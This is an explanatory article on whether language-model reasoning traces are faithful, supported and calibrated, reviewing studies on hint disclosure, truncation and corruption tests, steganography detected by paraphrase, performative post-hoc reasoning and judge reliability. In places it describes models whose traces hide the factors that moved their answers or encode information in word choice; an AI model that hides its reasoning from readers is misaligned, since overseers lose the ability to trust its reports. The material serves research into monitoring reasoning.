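# Faithfulness and calibration of reasoning traces in large language models

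## What do faithfulness, support and calibration mean for a reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a large language model writes before giving its final answer to a question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm. Older models wrote traces when the prompt told them to think step by step. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write them without such a prompt, and their traces can run to hundreds of steps.

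*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses complexity theory to explain why traces help models get answers right. A transformer, the design behind most language models, performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, which is too few for some hard problems. If it writes partial results into the text and reads them back, the number of steps can grow with the problem. People also read traces as explanations, and that use has different requirements. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025. By this rough count, the central claims of 21.7% of the papers depended on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

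### How reasoning models learn to write traces

Much of the training behind reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and has the model attempt them. In the procedure described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a program extracts the final answer from the output and returns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the availability of such automatic checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. This kind of reward is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek-R1's training added a reward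 for correct formatting, but *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) points out that neither reward evaluated the reasoning itself. The model can therefore learn to produce whatever traces lead to right answers.

According to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026), the usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model samples a group of outputs, 64 in the original experiments. Each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ and has an advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. For example, if two of eight outputs are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73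 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With an outcome reward, every token in an output gets the same advantage, so training reinforces false steps as much as sound ones when the final answer is right, and penalizes both equally when it is wrong.

### Three properties that share a name

Researchers use "faithfulness" for at least three properties of a trace, which one example can distinguish. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training method that rewards supported steps, takes this question from the question-answering dataset MuSiQue: who was the original artist of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love", and when did he die? It is a two-hop question because finding the date of death requires knowing who the artist was. The paper's evidence set for the question, meaning the minimal facts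 needed to answer it, contains two statements: Freddie Mercury was the song's writer and original artist, and he died in 1991. (The band Queen recorded the song, with Mercury as writer and singer, but the dataset lists Mercury as the original artist, and the examples below follow it.) A good trace would read: "The original artist was Freddie Mercury. Freddie Mercury died in 1991. So the answer is 1991."

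Both steps of that trace are *supported*. A supported step follows from the given evidence or from earlier valid steps. Support is a relation between pieces of text, so a person or a program with the evidence can check it without access to the model. *FACT-E* (2026) measures something close to this under the name "intra-chain faithfulness", which covers the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content. Gui and colleagues also use "faithfulness" to mean support, but in a strict form that requires the knowledge used in a trace to match the evidence set exactly. A trace that added Mercury's birth in Zanzibar would fail, even though that fact is true. Nwadike and colleagues use "faithfulness" for something else, and call a property related to support "validity", meaning that the steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another.

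Faithfulness, in the strict sense, means *causal reliance*, the degree to which the model's answer depends on the trace it wrote. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a requirement that the prompt influence the answer only through the trace. The natural test is to alter a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes. Reading the trace cannot show whether the answer depends on it, because the model could write the same trace even if it would have given the same answer without it.

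*Disclosure* is whether the trace mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Experimenters usually study it by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer, and checking whether the trace mentions the hint when the model switches to that answer.

Four imagined responses to the question about the song show how the properties come apart.

| Response | Steps supported? | Answer relies on the trace? | Trace discloses what moved the answer? |
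|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorised "1991" in training. It writes the two correct steps, but would answer 1991 whatever the trace contained. | Yes | No | No |
| The trace names Elvis Presley as the artist, dates his death to 1977 and ends in 1977. Correcting the name changes the answer. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The prompt contains a professor's guess of 1987. The trace names Mercury, dates his death to 1987 and never mentions the professor. Correcting the date changes the answer. | No | Yes | No |
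| The prompt contains the same guess. The trace mentions it and adopts it, but the model answers 1987 even with the trace deleted. | No | No | Yes |

Researchers disagree about whether the response that never mentions the professor has an unfaithful trace. The common hint test would mark it as unfaithful because the hint is missing. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful, when any verbal account of a computation spread across a whole network has to leave things out. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the trace without appearing in it. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem but hold that any notable amount of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, because Zaman and Srivastava do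 not claim that all traces are faithful, but only that a missing hint does not prove a trace unfaithful.

Barez and colleagues set four criteria for a faithful trace. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning and not on some hidden factor. The trace must be complete, revealing the critical causes of the answer, and it must be sound by the standards of good reasoning. Relevance and dependence together roughly make up causal reliance, completeness is disclosure, and soundness is close to support, though this last match is the loosest. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly and a faithful trace would then show bad reasoning, but shortly afterwards they describe all four criteria as jointly necessary. The first position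 seems better, because the response about Presley is poor reasoning but, as far as anyone can tell from the set-up, an accurate record of how the model got to 1977.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) directly measures the gap between support and faithfulness. It compares the earlier steps that logically support a given step with the earlier steps on which the model's prediction of it depends, and counts any dependence beyond the logical support as unfaithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes faithfulness to the input from faithfulness to the model's own decision process, and observes that researchers often confuse them. Under that distinction, checking steps against supplied documents tests faithfulness to the input. A training method could greatly increase the share of supported steps and still produce the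 case in the first row of the table, where the trace is exemplary but has no effect on the answer.

### Why a convincing trace is weak evidence

Faithfulness, support and calibration all differ from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, before reasoning models existed. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction. They imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users who trust the better-looking explanations will make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to what drove any prediction. So neither people's opinions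 of an explanation nor their success in using it can measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation would pass an all-or-nothing test of faithfulness, since every explanation loses information, so they ask for measures of degree.

Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines also rule out answer keys and other human labels in tests of faithfulness, because these record what a model should do, not what it does. Gui and colleagues build their evidence sets from the dataset's own annotations, so their measure of support breaks this rule by design. That is fine for measuring support, but it means a high score for supported steps is not evidence of faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

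It is easy to mistake a reasoning model's plausible trace for a faithful one, partly because developers train for readability. DeepSeek's first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers trained the released model first on thousands of examples of a conversational, human-like thinking process, and then also for consistent language. The trace's fluency therefore comes partly from training aimed at readability, and is little evidence of how the model reaches answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues more generally that a trace can present a valid path to the solution that is not the path the model took.

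Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how little a step's wording reveals about its effect on the answer. They cut a trace off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked nearly alike, as both raised the possibility of an error in setting up the problem. The earlier step had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, but the later one, which uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text alone, did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the noise in the measurements would have allowed. The experiments used small open models, mostly on mathematics, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger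 systems, but the example is still a reason to be cautious about judging a step's importance by reading it.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, state the usual definition. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence, the model is perfectly calibrated when

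$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single answer of "1991, 90% sure" can't be calibrated or uncalibrated, no matter how well the evidence supports the steps before it.

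Real models miss the ideal, and the most common measure of how far is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

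The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, with $o_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score. If a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence each and gets six right, all ten answers fall into one bin, and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, which gives (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. If the model gives the same ten answers with 60% confidence, the ECE falls to zero, but the Brier score falls only to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24, because the model still gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

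The ECE doesn't measure how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. With ten bins, a model that puts 90% on the six right answers and 15% on the four wrong ones has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12, which is worse than the zero of the model that put 60% on everything. But its Brier score is 0.015, far better than the other model's 0.24, and most people would rather have it. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin for all ten answers, the first model's average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE drops to zero. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that if an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence is exactly $p$. Minimising it therefore doesn't reward a model for overstating or understating its confidence.

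### Where the confidence figure comes from

Both measures need a confidence score for each answer, which researchers can get in three ways. They can use the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. They can ask the model to state its confidence, say from 0 to 100. Or they can sample several responses to the same question and take the share that agree on an answer.

These measures of confidence can differ. Suppose we sample ten traces for the question about the song, and seven end in 1991 while three end in 1977 after naming Presley. Agreement on 1991 is 0.7. Within each trace, though, the probability of the answer tokens may be close to 1, because the preceding sentence already contains the year. If asked how sure it is, the model might write 95%. Each measure would have its own calibration error across a test set, so a claim that a training method improves calibration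 means little unless we know which measure it refers to.

Researchers often choose a measure of confidence based on what they can access. Mei and colleagues used stated confidence because the developers of the leading closed models generally do not release token probabilities. They also cite earlier findings that token probabilities can be well calibrated after pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, but that reinforcement learning from human feedback then makes that calibration worse. Measuring agreement between samples requires no access to the model's internals, but each extra sample takes more computation. Du and colleagues measured agreement in this sense when they drew 50 continuations from each step, though they used it to find out which steps mattered, not as a confidence score.

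### Two meanings of overconfidence

Overconfidence ordinarily means confidence that exceeds accuracy. A model that is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Mei and colleagues use the word this way when they report that reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 often stated confidence above 85% in answers that were wrong.

Gui and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean answering when the model should abstain by saying "I don't know". Some of their questions come with documents that lack a necessary fact. If the document that dates Mercury's death is missing, the correct response to the question about the song becomes "I don't know". Any year then counts as a hallucination, including 1991, even if the model correctly remembers that date from its training. Abstaining on a question that the documents do answer counts as a miss. The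 paper's theory defines overconfidence without using a confidence score. A model is overconfident when training drives its miss rate to zero because it has learned to attempt every question.

A model can abstain correctly but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose the documents answer 60 of 100 questions. One model attempts all 100, states 60% confidence each time, and gets only the 60 answerable questions right. Its calibration error is zero, but it should have abstained on the other 40. Another model abstains on exactly those 40, as Gui and colleagues would want, and states 99% confidence in each of its other answers. It gets 48 of those 60 right, so its confidence exceeds its 80% accuracy by 19 points.

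A rule that makes a model abstain when its confidence is low links calibration to abstention. Gui and colleagues train a baseline model to state its confidence, then use a threshold of 0.5 to decide when it refuses. How well such a rule works depends on how accurate the stated confidence is. Without such a rule, a proof that a training objective stops a model from attempting every question does not show whether the model's confidence in the answers it does give matches their accuracy.

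## Are the steps of a trace supported by the evidence?

To measure support, researchers usually split the trace into sentences, compare each one with the evidence, and combine the verdicts into a score.

What counts as evidence depends on the task. For a question about a document, the checker compares each sentence with the document. In mathematics there is usually nothing to look up, so the checker compares a step with a reference solution or with the earlier steps it builds on. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) calls these two criteria groundedness and validity, and adds coherence and utility. A step can fail several of these criteria at once. The checker can be a person, a program or another language model. Nwadike and colleagues recommend programs wherever possible, for example to verify arithmetic, check a formal proof or replay a tool call, because people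 and language models may judge a step by how plausible it sounds.

### How the score depends on the counting rule

If 5% of a model's steps are unsupported, its share of supported steps is 95%, however long its traces are. Another common score, the share of traces with no unsupported steps, depends heavily on length. If each step independently has a probability $q$ of being unsupported, a trace of $N$ steps has no unsupported steps with probability $(1-q)^N$. At $q = 0.05$, that is 36% for traces of 20 steps and 0.6% for traces of 100.

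Length also affects scores that stop at the first error. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models written procedures of 5 to 95 simple arithmetic steps. The largest model, Kimi-K2.5, has 1.1 trillion parameters. A program checked each value against the model's own earlier values, so one slip did not make every later step wrong. Among the models that showed their steps, the average share of steps before the first error fell from 89% on the shortest procedures to 28% on the longest. This looks as if the models became much worse at individual steps, but it need not mean that. With a constant error rate $q$, the expected share is

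$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-q)^k,$$

and an error rate just under 4% gives 89% for 5 steps and about 26% for 95. The calculation treats all the models as one and their errors as independent, so it is only rough, but length alone could account for most of the fall.

Requiring every step to be correct is especially harsh on reasoning models, which often make mistakes and then correct them. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps of 1,260 traces build on one another. One model, QwQ-32B, averaged about 456 steps on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. If each step had a 1% chance of being wrong, only about 1% of traces that long would be free of errors. The reasoning models checked and revised their work about 19 times in the course of a trace, and most of their erroneous steps were not linked in the text to the derivation of the final answer.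 A language model labelled these links with only moderate accuracy, and they did not match measured causal dependencies between steps. Even so, one wrong step in a trace of this kind is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Unsupported sentences in answers about news articles

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether the reasoning steps of small models are supported by the text they are given. The paper also proposes a training method called FaithRL, which is separate from Gui and colleagues' method of the same name. Before any training, the researchers gave existing models news articles and questions from the NewsQA dataset and told them to answer only from the article. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then labelled each sentence of the traces as consistent with the article, inconsistent with it, or neutral. Neutral sentences, such as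 "Wait, I need to think", did not count against the trace. The judge received the article and the sentence but not the rest of the trace, so it may have rejected some valid inferences from earlier steps.

| Result on NewsQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers supported by the article | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Traces with no unsupported sentence | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| Traces with no unsupported key sentence | 39.1% | 52.9% |
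| Unsupported sentences when the answer was right / wrong | 21.0% / 40.6% | 8.3% / 19.7% |
| Unsupported key sentences when the answer was right / wrong | 19.3% / 35.8% | 7.0% / 18.8% |

(The paper's formula for the last two rows adds up the supported sentences, but its description and the pattern of results show that it means the unsupported ones.)

Nie and colleagues identified the key sentences to try to exclude material with little bearing on the answer. They removed sentences one at a time and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. They first found the sentence in the trace whose removal made the answer hardest to predict. Then they found the sentence that mattered most to that one, and repeated this step until they reached the article. For the DeepSeek model, 39.1% of the resulting paths had no unsupported sentences.

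Nie and colleagues conclude that unsupported claims are more common in traces than in answers. For the DeepSeek model, this depends on the counting rule. The judge found 32.6% of its answers unsupported, which lies between the 21.0% and 40.6% it found for sentences. An answer is judged once, but a trace counts as clean only if every sentence passes. The rise in clean traces from 6% to 39.1% when only key sentences are counted probably has a similar explanation. Key sentences were nearly as likely to be unsupported as the rest, so the key paths are cleaner mainly because they are shorter. The per-sentence figures are therefore more informative than the 6%, but they are still bad, since the judge rejected about one sentence in five even when the model's answer was right.

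To test whether unsupported sentences in a trace do harm, Nie and colleagues took cases where the trace contained one but the answer was correct. They showed GPT-5.2 the article, the question and the trace, with the unsupported sentence marked, and asked for five new questions likely to provoke the same mistake. The model under test answered each new question five times, and the researchers kept the one it got wrong most often for the final set. On that set, the DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers 59.5% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 48.8%.

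Picking the worst of five questions inflates these rates. If the DeepSeek model had the same 32.6% chance of an unsupported answer on every new question as on the original ones, luck alone would raise its reported rate to about 57%, assuming that rate counts the same five answers used to pick the question. For Qwen3-1.7B the same calculation gives only about 23%, so luck cannot explain its result. However, much of it may be due to the instructions to GPT-5.2, which called for highly adversarial questions in which the wrong line of reasoning looked simpler than the right one, with an extra distractor to reinforce the mistake. The experiment had no comparison set of equally adversarial questions built from *supported* sentences, so it shows that these models are easy to mislead about an article, but not how much the unsupported sentences contributed.

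### Traces that a program can check

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM instead of model judges. iGSM generates school-style word problems and records which quantities each quantity depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. A correct trace gives 18 ilea, 21 manatees and 21 glands, then 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and finally 21 × 16 = 14 organs in the marsh.

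A program checks that the trace defines every quantity before using it, that each step uses exactly the inputs the problem specifies, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity to be found. A trace that added the ilea to the number of manatees instead of the number of glands would still get 16, because both numbers are 21, but it would fail the check on inputs.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, and tested the models on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23 (750 of 2,376). Just over half of those 750 traces passed every automated check on form and arithmetic, so a reader could have found the fault only by comparing the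 trace with the problem.

In 377 of the 750 traces, a step used the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the wrong inputs happened to give the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such accidents are much more common with only 23 possible values than in ordinary arithmetic, so the 31.6% is a poor guide to other tasks. Valid traces were still more likely to be correct. At 23 operations, 94% of them ended in the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones.

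Other models in the study were trained on deliberately damaged traces. One learned from traces copied from unrelated problems and never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. Problems in this range can be solved without a trace, however, and a model trained to do so got 88%. Stronger evidence comes from a model whose training traces began with a scrambled passage, about a fifth of the text, followed by normal steps. None of its traces passed the checks, but on problems with 23 operations it got 60% of answers right, about the same as the 58% for the model trained on clean traces. A trace can evidently help a model reach a correct answer without being a valid derivation of it. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from such small models to frontier systems, and they did not test whether the traces were faithful in the sense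 that the answers causally depended on them.

### How reliable are model judges?

Most traces are in ordinary language, which a program can't check, so researchers usually use a model as the judge. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested three such judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, on 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical version. When asked about that step alone, the judges detected 82.7% to 94.7% of the replacements but also rejected 10.4% to 29.6% of the original, correct steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had both the highest detection rate and the most false alarms.

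The judges did worse on whole solutions. They reported an error in 40.4% to 54.9% of the flawless solutions and identified the exact faulty step in only 55.8% to 68.0% of the altered ones. They were also poor at noticing gaps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution, the judges still gave average completeness scores of about 3 out of 4. GPT-4.1, which had access to the full solutions, gave an average of 2.2.

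False alarms make the share of clean traces hard to interpret. If a judge wrongly rejects 10.4% of good sentences and its errors are independent, it would pass only 27% of fully supported 12-sentence traces. False alarms distort the share of unsupported steps less, and one can correct for them. If a judge catches a fraction $d$ of bad steps, wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of good ones, and reports a share $r$ as unsupported, the true share is $(r-f)/(d-f)$. With o4-mini's rates of 92% and 10.4%, a reported 21% would correspond to a true share of about 13%. These rates come from planted mistakes in mathematics, so they may not apply to Qwen3-32B reading news articles. Nie and colleagues had people check 200 responses, but that tested HHEM-2.1, the smaller classifier they use in training, rather than Qwen3-32B.

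According to *FACT-E*, models tend to approve of their own outputs, and they mistake overlapping words or familiar phrasing for a logical connection. Both habits help explain the errors. To reduce their influence, the paper shows the judge two continuations of the same partial trace, the original and one with a deliberate error, and counts how often the judge prefers the original. A model wrote both in the same style, so familiarity is less likely to sway the judge. But the judge only compares the two, so it can still prefer a flawed step to a worse one.

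Traces from stronger models may also be harder to judge. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, then tested automatic methods against the labels. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that are flagged. On the factual questions of TruthfulQA, the best judge scored 76.1 on traces from the small model Qwen2.5-7B but only 50.9 on traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random guessing scored 34.8 on both, so a difference in the share of unfaithful traces does not explain the gap. In mathematics, such a difference explains part of the gap, because random guessing also scored much lower on traces from the stronger models.

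The experts could not see inside the models, so they relied on signs in the text, most often skipped steps and selective explanations. Their labels therefore combine judgments of support with guesses about causal reliance. Even so, a judge that looked for errors step by step usually agreed with the experts less than one that assessed the whole trace. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that a trace with a mistaken step can still be faithful, like the one that named Presley.

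### Looking only at correct answers

Some studies examine only the traces that end in a correct answer. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, restricted their search for illogical shortcuts in university competition mathematics in this way. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how the restriction changes a score. Let $A$ be 1 if a trace passes the test and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if the answer is correct. The score on correct answers then exceeds the score on all answers by

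$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

If traces that pass tend to come with correct answers (a positive covariance), scoring only the correctly answered problems makes the model look better. Pan and Pan changed one value in an arithmetic problem and tested whether models gave the right new answer. This measures how models respond to an intervention, not whether their steps are supported. GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7% of all problems but on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. All four models that made mistakes on the original problems had a higher pass rate on the ones they had answered correctly, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the models individually.

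The formula is an algebraic identity, so it also applies to support. In the iGSM results at 23 operations, 68% of traces with correct answers were valid, compared with 42% of all traces. In Shen and colleagues' labels, 77% of traces with correct answers were faithful, compared with 67% of all traces.

Someone deciding how far to trust a model's traces in general needs the rate for all answers. The rate among correct answers is the relevant one for training with an outcome reward, because the reward reinforces those outputs.

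## Does the answer depend on the trace, and does the trace disclose what moved it?

Even a trace whose steps are all supported may have no effect on the answer. To test this, researchers change the trace, or the model's access to it, and check whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. In their truncation test, they cut each trace after every sentence and recorded the model's answer from what was left. In the trace about "Crazy Little Thing Called Love", for example, if the model already answers 1991 after reading only "The original artist was Freddie Mercury", the sentence about his death makes no difference to the answer. They called reasoning post-hoc when the model wrote it after settling on its conclusion.

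They also inserted mistakes into traces and reworded them. If we change 1991 to 1981 in the trace and the model then answers 1981, it relied on that step. Rewording tests for steganography, in which a model hides information in its choice of words. A paraphrase keeps the visible meaning but destroys the hidden information, so a changed answer is a warning sign. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the main finding of these experiments was that the trace determined the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

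These interventions can understate or overstate how much the answer depends on the trace. A model that corrects an inserted mistake will give the same answer as before, even though it used the trace. A mangled trace may also change the answer just because the text is unlike anything the model would have written. Lanham and colleagues also point out that post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. A model might recall the answer immediately and then write down the same facts it had recalled.

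A cruder version of the test compares a model's answers with and without a trace, and treats matching answers as a sign of unfaithfulness. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the answers matched mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, but that unfaithful traces were more common where its belief was weak. Matching answers may therefore mainly identify questions that the model finds easy, rather than unfaithful traces.

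### The information-flow definition

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* starts from a more general idea. If the trace carries the reasoning, then once we know the trace, the prompt should tell us nothing more about the answer. With $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the trace (the chain of thought) and $A$ for the answer, the condition is that the conditional mutual information is close to zero:

$$I(P;A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \approx 0.$$

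Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer in bits. The formula measures how much that uncertainty falls when someone who has read the trace also sees the prompt.

Suppose that half of the prompts about the song include a professor's guess of 1987. A model always writes the same trace, "The original artist was Freddie Mercury, so I need the year he died", then answers 1987 if the prompt includes the guess and 1991 otherwise. Given only the trace, the two answers are equally likely, so $H(A \mid C)$ is 1 bit. Given the prompt as well, the answer is certain, so $H(A \mid P, C)$ is 0. The difference, 1 bit, is the prompt's influence on the answer that bypasses the trace. If the guess changes the answer in only half of the prompts that include it, the two entropies are about 0.81 and 0.5 bits, and about 0.31 bits bypass the trace.

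Another model writes "He died in 1987" in its trace when the guess is present and "He died in 1991" when it is not, then copies the year into its answer. The trace determines the answer, so both entropies are zero and the model meets the condition, even though its trace never mentions the professor. The paper calls the condition "completeness", but a trace can satisfy it without disclosing where an error came from.

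A model that memorised 1991 and would give that answer whatever it wrote in the trace also meets the condition, because no effect of the prompt on the answer is left to explain. The paper therefore also requires the trace to be sufficient, meaning that $H(A \mid C)$ is low, and necessary, meaning that changing the trace changes the answer.

The researchers estimate completeness and necessity by blocking the model from reading either the prompt or the trace when it produces its answer, and measuring how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift. They also use gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's representation of each token, and compare the total for the prompt with that for the trace. They tested these measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged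 the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As expected, the gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The measure that blocks the trace ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful, and the researchers conclude that this measure is biased.

That conclusion may be premature. The judges assessed whether the trace disclosed what influenced the answer, while blocking the trace tests whether the answer depends on it. The model whose trace disclosed less may have depended on its trace more. With only two models, a measure also has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck.

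*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* applies similar mathematics to the steps within a trace. It defines the unfaithful share as $D_1/(D_1+D_2)$, where $D_1$ is the information that steps draw from earlier steps that don't logically support them, and $D_2$ is the information they draw from those that do. In mathematics and multi-hop questions, a larger unfaithful share consistently went with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions. This fits the finding about weak beliefs, although the two papers measure unfaithfulness differently. The unfaithful share had a weak or inconsistent link with whether answers were correct, so one can't screen for unfaithful traces by checking answers.

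### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Researchers can also look inside the model, rather than edit the trace, for signs that it has already chosen an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens after each step of the trace. This technique converts an intermediate internal state into next-token probabilities, as if that state came from the final layer. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two signals agree on a step if both are present or both are absent. If a model commits at step 2 of 10 but first writes the answer at step 10, they agree only on steps 1 and 10, or 20% of the trace.

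Agreement averaged 61.9% across nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. It varied much more by task than by model, from 91.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of knowledge-heavy questions to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems. Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58.0% were what Li and colleagues call confabulated steps, in which the model keeps writing what looks like deliberation while the probability of the answer barely changes.

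Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues report that the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step, but they define such steps by the lack of change. Their threshold of 0.3 is also below the probability of guessing correctly between two possible answers, so some early commitments on such questions may be little better than guesses. The results were stable for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but that range doesn't rule out the problem. An intervention provides better support: replacing the text of purely confabulated steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. At least in these models, much of the text written after the apparent commitment did nothing for the answer.

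Agreement also tended to be lowest where writing a trace improved accuracy most. So a useful trace may still be a poor record of when the model reached its answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's internal state when it answers directly with its state when it answers after reading its own trace. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the internal state into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In the direct run, removing the features that were active in both cases greatly lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect.

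Overlap between the two runs poorly predicted this effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median causal effect 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Some of the shared features that mattered did not correspond to any words in the trace.

Wang and colleagues interpret a large causal effect as evidence that a trace is faithful, but it isn't evidence that the model relies on the trace's text. They studied only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without a trace. A model that recalls 1991 in both conditions could use the same features each time and get a high score, even though deleting its trace wouldn't change its answer.

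### What lets a model answer without reasoning

How much a model relies on its trace depends partly on whether it can solve the problem without writing out steps. The trace may be optional if the model can, but otherwise the work must go through the text, where someone can read it.

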